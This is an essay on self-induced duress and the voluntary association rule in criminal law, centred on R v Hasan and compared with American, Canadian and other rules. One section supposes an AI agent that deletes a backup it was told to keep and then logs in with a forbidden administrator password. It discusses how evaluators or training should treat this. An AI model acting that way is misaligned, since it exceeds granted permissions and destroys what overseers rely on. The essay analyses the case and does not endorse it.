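# Self-induced duress and prior fault: when an AI agent's own earlier choices should cost it an excuse

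## What is duress, and how can someone lose it as a defence?

Duress is a criminal defence for someone who commits a crime because of a serious threat that a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in to. In England it leads to a full acquittal. But courts usually refuse the defence to people who exposed themselves to the threat by an earlier choice, most often the choice to associate with criminals. Lawyers call this self-induced duress, and the English rule against it is called voluntary association.

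That rule was at issue in a case reported in 1999, in which two men, Baker and Ward, had robbed a superstore with an imitation pistol. They said they had been dealing in cannabis and had failed to pay for a supply that cost £10,000, and that threats and violence over the debt had then driven them to carry out the robbery on orders. The Court of Appeal's *Z, R v* (2003) records that the jury asked the judge whether defendants who had joined a group that traded in illegal drugs could say that they had not voluntarily joined one that might involve them in armed robbery.

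The jury's question was a good one, because the two men had freely chosen to enter the cannabis trade, even though they may have had no real choice on the day of the robbery. They won their appeal, partly because of how the judge answered the jury. The House of Lords has since made the rule much stricter in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), now the leading English case.

A similar question comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent can act without permission early in a task, end up with only bad options, and then break a rule to get out of that situation. Whoever judges the agent has to decide whether the situation counts in its favour when the agent caused it.

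### The elements of duress

Duress is an excuse, which is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was still wrong. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) contrasts excuses with justifications, which apply when the act did more good than harm. Someone who destroys a house to stop a fire from consuming a town has a justification. A man who robs a shop because a gang has threatened his children has still wronged the shopkeeper, and the law excuses him only because it cannot fairly blame him for giving in to the threat.

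Judges developed the English defence of duress case by case, and no statute defines it. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which guides judges on directing juries, summarises the cases, and its account can be reduced to five conditions.

Duress requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant, a member of the immediate family or someone for whom the defendant might reasonably feel responsible. A threat to lock someone up or cause serious psychological injury is not enough. The person making the threat must also demand that the defendant commit the crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), gives the example of Cole, who robbed several building societies to repay a debt after a loan shark threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence. He could not plead duress because the loan shark had demanded repayment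 but had never told him to rob anyone.

The defendant must reasonably believe in the threat, but the belief can be mistaken, and the threat can reach the defendant through someone else. In the Court of Appeal case *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016), Olivia Brandford, aged 18, had hidden 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin inside her body for her boyfriend, a drug dealer. He had told her that things would go badly for him if he failed to deliver. The trial judge thought that a threat she knew of only through her boyfriend could not support the defence. The appeal judges disagreed, because a crime boss can send threats through a messenger.

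Duress also requires that a sober person of reasonable firmness, of the defendant's age and sex, would have been liable to give in. This excludes defendants who are merely timid. In *R v. Kashif Mumtaz SIDDIQI* (2000), a Court of Appeal case, a boy of 13 had acted as lookout while two 17-year-olds robbed a Burger King at a theme park. He said that one of them had a knife and had warned him not to back out. Under the rules the court quoted from an earlier case, *Bowen*, a jury could consider his youth but not whether he scared more easily than other boys, and the trial judge refused to hear psychiatrists who would have said that he did. The jury could have considered a recognised psychiatric condition. *Bowen* also rules out any weakness caused by drink, drugs or glue-sniffing, so a defendant's own earlier conduct can matter even before the question of gang involvement arises.

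The defendant must have had no reasonable way to escape the threat. If he did not expect the violence to follow at once or almost at once, a jury will probably conclude that he could have gone to the police. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a defendant who could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years. Brandford's defence failed partly on this ground. She had gone out alone to buy latex gloves, watched her boyfriend wrap the drugs and suggested going to the police. The next day, she travelled to Portsmouth with him, with the drugs still inside her.

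The last condition concerns voluntary exposure. Under the Judicial College's model direction, the jury asks whether the defendant voluntarily got into a position where he knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that other people might use threats of violence to compel him to commit crime. The plainest case is *Regina v Sharpe* (1987), in which a member of a gang of robbers pleaded duress. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, denied the defence to anyone who joins a gang knowing that it might press him to offend, and who is still an active member when the pressure comes. Brandford failed the same condition on much weaker facts. She had stayed with her boyfriend through eight months in which he was pepper-sprayed, his friend was murdered and he himself was stabbed. The Court of Appeal thought the risk of coercion was obvious by then. Her case gives some idea of how far the rule now extends beyond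 joining a gang.

The defendant only has to point to some evidence of duress. The prosecution must then make the jury sure that at least one condition fails. If no reasonable jury could accept the defence, the judge may withhold it from them, as Brandford's judge did. Duress is never a defence to murder, attempted murder or a few other very serious offences, although it is a defence to conspiracy to murder. The courts also recognise duress of circumstances, where the danger comes from the situation rather than from someone giving orders, and the same restrictions apply.

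### Four levels of fault

Some people who expose themselves to threats are more to blame than others. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, grades fault in four levels, which also help with English cases. Suppose a man joins a gang whose leader later threatens to kill him unless he robs a shop.

- Purpose: he joins because he wants the threat. He means to rob the shop anyway and plans to say that the gang made him do it.
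- Knowledge: he would rather nobody threatened him, but he is practically certain that it will happen, because the leader has done it to every recruit.
- Recklessness: he has heard that the leader sometimes forces members to rob, sees that he is running a real and unjustified risk, and joins for the money all the same.
- Negligence: the possibility never crosses his mind, although any sensible person who knew what he knew about the gang would have thought of it.

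A man is not at fault if he takes a job at what looks like an ordinary garage and learns only later that robbers own it. If they threaten him at once and he has no way out, he can still plead duress.

The most important distinction in practice is between recklessness and negligence. Under a subjective test, a person loses the defence only if they actually foresaw the risk of coercion, so someone who was merely negligent keeps it. English law has used an objective test since *Hasan*, so a person also loses the defence if they ought reasonably to have foreseen that risk.

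Baker and Ward dealt in cannabis on purpose, but that does not settle how much they were at fault for being coerced. They might have known the coercion would come, taken a chance on it, or never thought about it.

### The earlier act and the later act

In every case of this kind, a person first makes a choice that puts them in a bad position, and then does something wrong while in it. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) calls these two moments T1 and T2. He sees no theoretical difficulty, because a person can be culpable at T1 and blameless at T2, and the law need only assess each moment separately.

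Courts find it harder, because a criminal trial is about the later act. If the charge is robbery on a stated date, the jury normally asks what the defendant did and what was in his mind on that date. *Z*, the case that later went to the House of Lords as *Hasan*, illustrates the difficulty. The trial judge had remarked to the jury that the defendant's family came to no harm after the burglary he was charged with. The Court of Appeal called this immaterial, since the issue was how matters stood or appeared at the time. Yet the next question on the judge's list required the jury to look back five months and consider whether the defendant would have been in trouble at all if he had stopped associating with the man who threatened him. The appeal judges criticised the wording of that question but did not object to looking back.

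Refusing the defence because of an earlier choice can lead to a conviction out of proportion to that choice. The earlier act may be a lesser crime than the later one, or no crime at all, yet a defendant who loses the defence is convicted of the same offence as someone who committed it without being threatened. Under an objective test, a person can be guilty of robbery, which requires dishonesty and an intention to steal, when he lost the defence only because he was careless about whom he associated with.

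A rule about prior fault must also settle how far back to look, and for what. Robinson found that American statutes in 1985 were badly inconsistent on this. He imagines a camper whose vehicle has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. The camper burns a firebreak to limit the damage. Several states would have denied him a defence to arson for burning the firebreak because he had helped to cause the emergency, even if he was not at fault. Robinson's other example is sillier, and I think more damaging to the statutes. A householder paints his house a colour that upsets a neighbour, who attacks him for it. Read literally, some self-defence laws would have denied the householder the right to fight back because he had "provoked" the attack.

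Ignoring the earlier act is no better, because a man who joins a gang to acquire an excuse would then get one. Most of the law refuses him the defence. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most theorists would instead allow the defence but punish him for contriving the excuse.

### What an AI agent could lose

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database. It tells the agent to keep a backup and not to use the administrator's password. Early in the job, the agent deletes the backup to free some disk space. An hour later the transfer fails halfway, and the only quick way to save the records is to log in with the administrator's password, which the agent does. If a faulty disk had destroyed the backup, many people would be inclined to be lenient with the agent for using the password. It is less clear that they should be when the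 agent itself deleted the backup.

No published work seems to apply the voluntary association rule to a case like this, so any answer has to be inferred from rules that courts made for people. The answer also depends on which consequence is at issue, because an excuse that fails as a defence can still reduce a sentence. Brandford lost her defence, but the Court of Appeal cut her sentence from 28 months to 21, partly because her boyfriend had duped or pressed her into helping. For an AI agent, "losing an excuse" could mean at least four things.

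It could mean moral blame. The agent would then deserve blame for using the password, as Baker and Ward perhaps deserved it for the robbery. This assumes that an AI agent can deserve blame, since otherwise it would not need an excuse and would have none to lose.

A criminal court cannot try the agent, so any legal liability would fall on a person or a company: the developer, the business that ran the agent, or whoever set the task. If the customers sued, the business might argue that its software had faced an emergency. The deleted backup would weaken that argument and raise the question of why nobody had prevented the deletion.

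It could mean the verdict of an evaluator, who puts models through test scenarios and reports how they behave. One evaluator might record the login as unauthorised access, and another might note that the agent had no good option left. An evaluator who had read the whole record, including the deletion, would have reason to mark the model down, though perhaps more for the deletion than for the login. Unlike a jury's verdict, an evaluator's is partly a forecast of what the model will do elsewhere.

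It could also mean a penalty in training, where developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. Developers can apply this penalty without finding the model to blame, but they have to choose which step to penalise. If they penalise only the login, the model may learn to let the records be lost and still delete backups. Penalising the deletion targets the step that made the login seem necessary.

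## What did R v Hasan decide about people who join criminals?

Aytach Hasan was a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. In the summer of 1999 she began a relationship with Frank Sullivan, who also became her minder. According to Hasan's evidence, which the House of Lords later summarised, Sullivan had a reputation for violence and drug dealing and wanted Hasan gone. Hasan stopped working for Taeger after a row that autumn, but he kept some connection with the couple because she was renting his flat and owed him rent.

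Around Christmas, Sullivan came looking for the key to a red Rover. He talked about a big cocaine deal, implied that he had killed two dealers, and said he had killed another man by injecting him with heroin. He offered to show Hasan the body in the boot of the Rover. Hasan was not sure whether to believe him. Police did find a body in the boot in April 2000, but a jury later acquitted Sullivan of murder.

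Hasan said that Sullivan and a stranger ambushed him outside his home one morning in January 2000. Sullivan told him to steal the money from a safe that Hasan had seen at a client's house the previous August and had described to Taeger in Sullivan's presence. He threatened to harm Hasan and his family if Hasan refused. The stranger drove Hasan straight to the house, gave him a knife and said he had a gun himself. Hasan broke in through a window while the householder barricaded himself in a back room. Hasan could not open or lift the safe, and he ran off with the alarm ringing.

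At Hasan's trial in 2001, the judge gave the jury four questions about duress. The defence would fail if the jury were sure that the answer to any one of them went against him.

1. Did threats drive him to commit the burglary, because he genuinely believed that his family would otherwise suffer serious harm or death?
2. Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same?
3. Could he have avoided doing it without harm coming to his family?
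4. Did he voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew that he was likely to face threats?

The jury convicted him of aggravated burglary, which is burglary with a weapon, and the judge sentenced him to nine years. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows which question decided the verdict. The Court of Appeal thought the jury might well have rejected his whole story at the first question, which would mean that nobody had coerced the defendant in the leading English case on voluntary association.

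### Threats of violence, or threats to make someone commit a crime?

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, partly for reasons unrelated to Hasan's association with criminals. The prosecution had cross-examined him about a conversation that the police had promised to keep confidential. The judges also thought the third question might have confused the jury, but the lasting argument was about the fourth.

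Hasan's barrister first argued that the jury should never have been asked that question, because not every association with a criminal counts. Barristers associate with criminals to defend them, and a woman may have a violent partner. The judges replied that organised prostitution is usually linked to violence, and that Hasan, Taeger and Sullivan had for a time belonged to the same organisation. But they accepted the barrister's fallback argument that a defendant lost the defence only if he had anticipated threats to make him commit the type of crime charged. Hasan could have told the jury that nothing about working for an escort agency had led him to expect to be forced into an aggravated burglary.

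Earlier courts had not needed to be so precise. In *Fitzpatrick*, a Northern Irish case of 1977, the defendant had joined the IRA. Lord Chief Justice Lowry refused duress to people who associate with violent criminals and voluntarily risk being compelled to commit crimes. *Sharpe*, the case about a gang of robbers, set a similar rule for anyone who knowingly joins a gang that might press him to offend. A terrorist or an armed robber should expect his associates to use violence, including to make him take part in terrorism or robbery.

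The defendant in *Regina v Shepherd* (1987) had joined a shoplifting gang, and one of its members then threatened him. The trial judge withheld duress from the jury. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had taken the risk of that man's violence simply by joining. So membership of a criminal group was not enough to lose the defence unless its members might foreseeably turn on each other.

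*Baker and Ward*, the 1999 appeal of the two cannabis dealers who robbed a superstore, added the requirement about the type of crime. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the men knew that the group might make them commit offences to obtain money. The appeal court held that this test was too broad, and that the men would lose the defence of duress only if they had been aware of a risk that the group would use violence to make them commit offences like the robbery.

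Two cases about drug users soon supported the opposite view. Heath, a heroin user, owed his supplier £1,500 and agreed under threat to work as a courier. Harmer's case was almost identical. Nobody disputed that he had expected violence if he failed to pay, but he said he had not foreseen that his supplier would use it to make him commit a crime. The appeal judges thought this irrelevant. Both men lost the defence because they had knowingly exposed themselves to unlawful violence by running up their debts.

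The criminal lawyer Sir John Smith criticised this reasoning in a commentary that the Court of Appeal quoted in Hasan's case. He wrote that someone who owes money to drug dealers may expect them to force him to pay, but that this is quite different from forcing him to commit a crime. The judges agreed. They gave the example of a member of a gang of pickpockets, who might expect threats if he tried to stop picking pockets. The judges saw no reason in principle why he should lose the defence if the gang unexpectedly forced him to carry out an armed robbery, though they accepted that policy might justify a stricter rule.

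### What Lord Bingham changed

In March 2005 the House of Lords took the harsher view and restored Hasan's conviction. Lord Bingham gave the main opinion, and the majority agreed with him. E-Law Resources' *R v Hasan* records that he thought *Baker and Ward* had misstated the law. Later courts have repeatedly quoted paragraphs 37 and 38, where he dealt with the point.

Under paragraph 37, a defendant loses the defence of duress if he foresaw a risk of being compelled by violence. He need not have foreseen aggravated burglary, a crime of similar seriousness, or even that he would be forced to commit a crime. Lord Bingham reasoned that a person who joins criminals has voluntarily surrendered his will to someone else's domination, so it should not matter whether he foresaw how the dominant person would exploit him. The pickpocket who expected a beating if he left the gang now has no defence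 of duress to the armed robbery.

In paragraph 38, Lord Bingham chose an objective test of foresight, which asks what the defendant ought reasonably to have foreseen, "placed as he was and knowing what he did". Because of that wording, the test does not assume the defendant knew more than he did.

The same paragraph extends the rule to anyone who "becomes or remains" associated with people engaged in crime. If a man takes a job at a garage, later discovers that robbers own it, and stays on for the wages, a court can hold his choice to stay against him. The threat can also come from the criminals' associates, so it made no difference that a stranger had gone to the house with Hasan.

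Lord Bingham's phrase gives less guidance on people who have tried to leave. Hasan told the jury that he had stopped associating with Sullivan but that Sullivan kept finding him. The trial judge left the jury to decide what to make of that, and the Lords found nothing wrong with his direction. In *Sharpe*, the defendant had to be an active member of the gang when the pressure came to lose the defence. Lord Bingham's wording does not clearly preserve that condition, though it is hard to see how someone who has really left "remains" associated.

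The Lords could have restored Hasan's conviction without adopting an objective test. The trial judge had asked the jury whether Hasan *knew* that he was likely to face threats, which is a subjective test and more generous to defendants than Lord Bingham's. The Lords only had to drop the requirement to foresee a particular type of crime, and could have left the choice between a subjective and an objective test for a case that depended on it. Lord Bingham went further because he wanted the law to discourage people from associating with known criminals, and he thought it should be slow to excuse the crimes of those who do.

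He also worried about proof, because the prosecution has to disprove duress and often has only the defendant's own account of a private conversation. In his first written defence statement, Hasan relied on duress but gave no details. He later told police about Sullivan's threats. At trial the two sides disputed whether he had placed the threats before or after the burglary, and the officers who had interviewed him could not say for certain.

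### Baroness Hale and the violent partner

Baroness Hale agreed that Hasan's conviction should stand, but she was the only member of the House to write at length about defendants who are not like gangsters. She did not see why a defendant's beliefs and frailties should be irrelevant to whether anyone could reasonably expect the defendant to resist. She would have let voluntary association with criminals defeat the defence only if there was a foreseeable risk that they would use threats to compel the defendant to commit some kind of crime.

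Baroness Hale disagreed with Lord Bingham's remark that it was not easy to imagine someone being coerced into acting lawfully. She gave the example of a battered wife who knows that her husband may use violence to make her cook, clean and have sex with him. If he then uses the same violence to make her shoplift or lie in court, Baroness Hale argued, her knowledge that he is violent should not deprive her of the defence of duress.

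She also doubted that the rule was ever meant for people in close personal or family relationships with the person threatening them. People join a gang for what they can get out of it, but a mother, child or wife has other reasons for being there and may find it very hard to leave. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law, had drafted a version of the rule that denied duress only to someone who took the risk "without reasonable excuse", and Baroness Hale thought those words could protect a woman in this position.

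Her colleagues did not take up the suggestion, and an article in Family Law calls this a missed opportunity. At the time, wives still had a separate defence of marital coercion under a 1925 Act. Parliament abolished that defence in 2014.

Lord Bingham's version contained one possible protection for such women, because his final answer referred to voluntary association with "others engaged in criminal activity". A woman whose partner was violent at home but not otherwise involved in crime might have argued that the rule did not apply to her. Three years later, the appeal judges made that argument much harder.

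### The rule after 2005

Israr Ali was 18 when he and another man took a car salesman on a test drive and robbed him of a Volkswagen Golf at knifepoint. According to the Court of Appeal's *Ali, R. v* (2008), his defence was that a friend, Bilal Hussein, had forced him to do it. Hussein had beaten him with a baseball bat and had previously made him steal three bottles of whiskey from a supermarket. Ali said that when they became friends he had not known Hussein was a criminal. His family had warned him to stay away from Hussein, but his brother explained that this was because Hussein had no job.

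The trial judge told the jury that Ali could not rely on duress if he chose company in which he ought to have foreseen compulsion by threats of violence. He did not tell them that the company had to be criminal. Ali's barrister argued that the judge should have done so, because Lord Bingham had referred to criminal activity. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. It thought Lord Bingham had mentioned criminal activity only because people who compel others by violence are nearly always engaged in it. A defendant who ought to have foreseen that kind of compulsion therefore cannot rely on duress, even if his associates were not engaged in other crime.

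This reading is sensible if the point of the rule is that people should not expose themselves to foreseeable danger and then rely on it as an excuse. But it fits badly with Lord Bingham's reason, which was to discourage association with known criminals. That policy does not explain why someone should lose a defence for associating with a violent man whom she does not know to be a criminal. The reading also makes the woman in Baroness Hale's example more likely to lose the defence, because she can certainly foresee her husband's violence. The Crown Prosecution Service's summary of *Hasan* for prosecutors still includes the criminal activity.

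The rule does not apply automatically to everyone who deals with violent people. Rakesh Lal, a deaf heroin user, admitted breaking into a car to steal the stereo but said his dealers had made him do it. He said they had got him addicted in 2001, stabbed and robbed him in 2004, and forced him to commit other crimes since. The trial judge decided that he had voluntarily exposed himself to the risk and withdrew duress from the jury. In *Lal, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal found his story unlikely but quashed the conviction. Neither barrister had been given a chance to address the trial judge on withdrawing the defence, and the prosecution conceded that the facts were not clear enough to take the question away from the jury. The decision leaves open how a jury should treat a defendant whose association with his dealers consists largely of an addiction they caused.

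No jury considered the defence of Olivia Brandford, the 18-year-old who carried drugs for her boyfriend. Her barrister argued on appeal in 2016 that she could not have volunteered for a risk she had understood only the night before. Until then she had thought her boyfriend, Dean Alford, sold cannabis, and she had encouraged him to give up crime and find a job. She only half believed his explanation of the pepper-spray attack, and his mother had told her that the stabbing was random.

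The Court of Appeal rejected her claim of duress on either view of the facts. If the attacks on Alford and the murder of his friend had not greatly frightened her, it was fanciful to say that hearing they were connected suddenly compelled her to carry drugs. If they were too alarming to brush aside, she should have seen the danger of staying with him.

The dilemma oversimplifies the facts. A young woman can explain away three violent incidents one at a time, then become terrified when she learns that the same people were behind all of them. Whether she should have made the connection sooner is a question for a jury. The judges mentioned her youth when they reduced her sentence, but not when they decided what she ought to have foreseen. Alford and his co-defendant, who ran the drug lines, had been allowed to put their pleas of duress to the jury, which rejected them. The judges conceded that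 this difference might look odd at first sight, but thought it had caused her no injustice. She would have lost anyway, because she had time to go to the police.

The defence can also fail despite evidence of abuse. In *Coats, Regina v* (2013), the Court of Appeal heard the appeal of a woman convicted of importing drugs, whose partner had since gone to prison for murder. A psychiatrist had concluded that she suffered from battered woman's syndrome, a pattern of psychological effects that can follow prolonged abuse. According to the case summary, the judges allowed for the fact that battered women often hide or understate the abuse, but they weighed this against the records made at the time of her complaints and dismissed the appeal.

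### Does deterrence justify the objective test?

Lord Bingham appeals to deterrence to answer the objection that mere carelessness can now lead to a conviction for an intentional crime. This works well enough against a man who sees the risk and joins the gang anyway, because he is weighing what he stands to gain, and the prospect of having no defence is one more reason to stay away.

Deterrence works much less well against a person who never thought about coercion, because she cannot be put off by losing a defence she does not expect to need. Hardly anyone choosing a boyfriend knows the law of duress. This weakens any comparison a supporter of the rule might draw with laws that punish carelessness to make people take more care, such as those on driving, because drivers know that careless driving is an offence. Anyone who did stop to think about violent company would already have the violence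 itself as a better reason to avoid it.

Lord Bingham doubted that the choice of test would matter much in practice. If a jury thinks that someone who mixed with known criminals should have foreseen coercion, it will rarely believe that he did not. He may well be right, but this weakens the case for the objective test. If most defendants would lose under either test, the objective one adds little deterrence. The additional defendants it catches are those whom a jury would have believed when they said they had not foreseen coercion, and they are likely to include the young, the naive and the infatuated.

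Brandford's trial judge gave a different reason, about the gangs rather than the recruits. She said that if a dealer's girlfriend could plead duress on the strength of his story about threats, dealers would not hesitate to dupe young women into carrying drugs. That danger is real, but the same argument would deny the defence to a stranger who has done nothing careless, because a gang can threaten the stranger just as easily. The law lets the stranger plead duress.

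The difficulty of proof is a better argument. A defendant can always say that he did not foresee the danger, and the prosecution then has to make a jury sure that he did. Still, juries decide what defendants foresaw in many other trials. In *R v G*, decided 17 months before *Hasan*, the Lords considered two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion in both cases, held that the boys could not be guilty of reckless damage unless they had actually been aware of the risk, because a conviction for serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind.

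The cases are not quite parallel. The boys had not meant to burn down the shop, whereas a defendant who pleads duress usually did mean to commit the robbery or carry the drugs. Hasan's case also had an innocent victim. The householder had a man with a knife in his home while his wife hid upstairs with their baby, and he had done nothing to bring Hasan and Sullivan together. These points justify keeping duress narrow, but they do not show that carelessness in choosing one's company is bad enough to lose the defence. The American Model Penal Code generally requires recklessness before a defendant loses it.

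A judge can impose a lighter sentence, as in Brandford's case, but she still has a conviction for conspiracy to supply class A drugs. A lighter sentence is also not guaranteed. In a 1975 case, Lord Edmund-Davies said that a man who chooses to expose himself to illegal compulsion might not even be able to rely on it in mitigation.

### Exploited defendants and the Modern Slavery Act

Parliament has since given some of these defendants another defence. Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers victims of slavery and exploitation who commit crimes as a result. An adult can use it if someone compelled her to commit the offence, the compulsion resulted from slavery or exploitation, and a reasonable person in her situation would have had no realistic alternative. The reasonable person shares her age, her sex and any physical or mental illness or disability.

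The defence is easier for children to satisfy. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* explains, using a 2022 drugs case, that a defendant who was under 18 at the time of the offence need not have been compelled to commit it. The offence must still be a direct consequence of the exploitation, and a reasonable person in the same position might have done the same. Not requiring compulsion suits these cases because drug gangs often recruit teenagers with money, gifts and flattery, and threaten them later if needed.

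Section 45 does not require a threat of death or serious injury. More importantly, it has no equivalent of the voluntary association rule. A 15-year-old who started running errands for a gang because he wanted new trainers does not automatically lose the defence, even if he should have foreseen the risk of being coerced. The prosecution can still use his early choices to argue that he was a willing dealer and not a victim.

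In an appeal described in CrimeLine's *MK and Persida Gega* (2018), prosecutors argued that because the section 45 defence was so much wider than duress, defendants should have to prove that it applied to them. The judges disagreed and applied the same burden of proof as for duress.

But Parliament also excluded a long list of serious offences, including robbery and aggravated burglary, so section 45 would not have helped Hasan, Ali, or Baker and Ward even if they had been badly exploited. Supplying drugs is not on the list. Brandford might have had an argument if she could have shown that Alford was exploiting her, but she carried the drugs in 2014, before the defence came into force, and it does not apply to earlier offences.

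Lurdita Baniulyte's case shows how much can depend on which defence the lawyers choose. Police found her with drugs and cash in a flat that dealers were using. According to CrimeLine's *Lurdita Baniulyte* (2025), she pleaded duress at trial, saying that other people had used threats and violence to force her to supply drugs. The jury convicted her in 2022. Nobody had advised her about section 45, although Mountford Chambers points out that a form from her first court appearance had described her as a potential victim of modern slavery with a possible defence of duress. The appeal judges quashed her convictions in 2025, and the prosecution did not oppose the appeal on its merits.

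Recent appeals have still concerned section 45 and decisions to prosecute, and they have not changed the rule in *Hasan*. The Court of Appeal's *Charlotte Finch v R* (2026) concerns a young woman who turned 18 just before the end of the period covered by the charges. The trial judge told the jury to treat her as a child throughout that period so that she could rely on the easier version of the defence.

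Maria Kwiatkowska's convictions went back further, with one dating from 2011, four years before section 45 existed. She said that she had committed all her offences under the control of a man in Poland who used threats, violence and sexual exploitation, and her lawyers said the abuse came from within her family and community. Solicitors Journal's *R v Maria Kwiatkowska* (2026) reports that the prosecution conceded it would have been highly unlikely to charge her had the facts been known. The judges agreed that the public interest had not required a prosecution. A person in her position can now be spared a conviction without a court deciding whether she should have foreseen what her family would make her do.

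## How do other legal systems limit self-induced duress?

Under *Hasan*, a man who was merely careless about whom he associated with loses the defence of duress entirely, even for a crime that requires intention. Several other legal systems are more lenient. Their rules differ on how blameworthy the earlier act must be, what the person must have foreseen, and whether the threat can still count partly in his favour.

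| Legal system | Fault needed in the earlier act | What the person must have foreseen | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (*Hasan*) | Negligence | A risk of compulsion by violence; it is enough that he ought to have foreseen it | The whole defence |
| Model Penal Code 2.09(2), as enacted in Hawaii | Recklessness, or negligence if the crime itself requires only negligence | That duress was probable | The whole defence, but a negligent person keeps it for crimes that require more than negligence |
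| New York | Intention or recklessness | That duress was probable | The whole defence |
| US federal courts (a common formula) | Recklessness or negligence | That someone would probably force him to commit a crime | The whole defence |
| Canada | Actual knowledge | That threats to make him commit an offence were possible | The whole defence |
| Australia (federal Criminal Code 10.2(3)) | Associating with the threatener in order to carry out a certain kind of conduct | Nothing, but the crime must involve that kind of conduct | The whole defence |
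| Germany (section 35) | Causing the danger, if the law can expect the person to accept it | The text sets no test | The excuse, though the court may reduce the penalty |
| India (section 32) | Entering the situation by choice, or from fear of anything less than instant death | For members of a robber gang, the gang's character | The whole defence |
| International Criminal Court (article 31(1)(d)) | No express rule for threats made by other people | The text sets no test | No express rule |

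The Court of Appeal's pickpocket, whose gang unexpectedly forces him into an armed robbery, has no defence of duress in England. He would have a good argument for the defence under Australia's federal code, and a German court could give him a shorter sentence.

### How the Model Penal Code treats recklessness and negligence

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962. It becomes law only when a state enacts it, often with changes. Hawaii kept very close to section 2.09(2), on self-induced duress, so the Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* is a good guide to how the section works.

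A defendant in Hawaii loses the duress defence completely if he recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable. If he did so negligently, he loses it only for offences that a prosecutor can prove by showing negligence.

Suppose a man takes a job driving for armed robbers without realising what they are, though any sensible person would have. They force him at gunpoint to drive them away from a robbery, and on the way he hits and kills a pedestrian. Prosecutors charge him with robbery and negligent homicide. Because he was only careless about his employers, he can plead duress to the robbery, which requires intention, but not to the homicide, for which carelessness is enough. If he had known the risk when he took the job, he would lose the defence to both charges. In England he would lose it to both even if he had not known.

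Under this rule, a court cannot convict the driver of an intentional crime just because he chose his employers carelessly, which answers much of the objection to Lord Bingham's objective test. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* contrasts a conscious decision to give in to a threat with inadvertently disregarding an unknown risk. The driver did decide to give in, but a person of reasonable firmness would have done the same, so his only fault was failing to notice the risk when he chose his employers.

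The rule on recklessness does not match fault to the crime in the same way. A man who joins a gang and recklessly risks being coerced loses the defence even to crimes that require intention, although he may not have intended to commit them when he joined. Robinson criticised fault-based rules of this general kind because they depend on how far someone was to blame for creating the situation, when they should depend on how far he was to blame, at that time, for the eventual offence.

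The Code is still narrower than English law in what the defendant must have foreseen. Lord Bingham referred to any risk of compulsion by violence, while the Code requires a situation in which duress was *probable*. A man who knows that his gang coerces one recruit in fifty has taken a risk, but could argue that duress was never probable. The Code also uses "duress" to mean force or threats that coerce someone into the conduct charged. Harmer, the English drug user, expected violence over his debts but did not expect his supplier to make him commit a crime. He would therefore have had a better argument in Hawaii than in the Court of Appeal.

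The pickpocket would have a weaker claim to the defence. He expected the gang to threaten him to keep him stealing, which is already coercion to commit crime, and section 2.09(2) does not require that he foresaw the particular crime. He would probably lose the defence if he had realised how likely those threats were.

### American states and federal courts

Robinson's 1985 survey listed 15 states and two territories that denied the duress defense entirely to people who were at fault for entering the coercive situation. All of them required at least recklessness or something close to it, such as "wanton" conduct. Most followed the Code in requiring that coercion was probable, but Arkansas, Colorado and Indiana required only that it was foreseeable, which is easier for the prosecution to show. Legislatures have since amended or renumbered some of these laws.

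New York was on that list, and its rule still has the same basic form. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Duress*, denies the defence to anyone who intentionally or recklessly enters a situation where duress is probable. It has no second rule for people who do so negligently. In New York, the careless driver could therefore plead duress to the negligent homicide as well as the robbery.

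Maine and New Jersey have both of the Code's rules, but they are stricter about killing. The Maine Legislature denies the duress defense to anyone who killed intentionally or knowingly, whatever they did beforehand. In New Jersey, duress can reduce murder to manslaughter but cannot excuse it. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction puts the recklessness rule in the main text and the negligence rule in a note for the judge, presumably because few trials for crimes of negligence involve duress.

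Congress has never defined duress, so federal judges apply a version they developed themselves. Many use a formula that denies the defence to a defendant who "recklessly or negligently" got into a situation where someone would probably force him to commit a crime. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the US Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this formula was accurate. Unlike the Model Penal Code, the formula lets negligence remove the defence to every crime, including intentional ones. A careless defendant can therefore be worse off in federal court than in a state court that follows the Code.

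### Actual knowledge in Canada

Canada's leading judgment on duress is *R v Ryan*. Nicole Ryan, whose husband had abused and threatened her, tried to hire a man to kill him, but the man was an undercover police officer. The trial judge acquitted her because of duress. In the Supreme Court's main opinion, LeBel and Cromwell (2013) held that duress did not apply because her husband had not used his threats to make her commit a crime. They nevertheless stopped the prosecution, partly because she had already been through nearly five years of proceedings and partly because the authorities had been quicker to protect her husband than to protect her.

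The judges discussed voluntary association to clarify the law of duress as a whole, although nobody had accused Ryan of joining a criminal group. They held that a defendant loses the defence if he takes part in a criminal association and *actually knew* that doing so might lead to threats to make him commit an offence. They rejected an objective test.

This test is harder to satisfy than Lord Bingham's in two ways. The prosecution has to show what the defendant actually knew, and he must have known that he risked being coerced to commit an offence, not just that he risked violence. But the judges required only that coercion was a possible result, so a defendant in Canada who knew of a small risk could lose a defence that he would keep under the Model Penal Code.

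Olivia Brandford, the 18-year-old who carried drugs for her boyfriend, would have had a better argument on voluntary association in Canada, where the court would have had to ask whether she actually knew of the danger.

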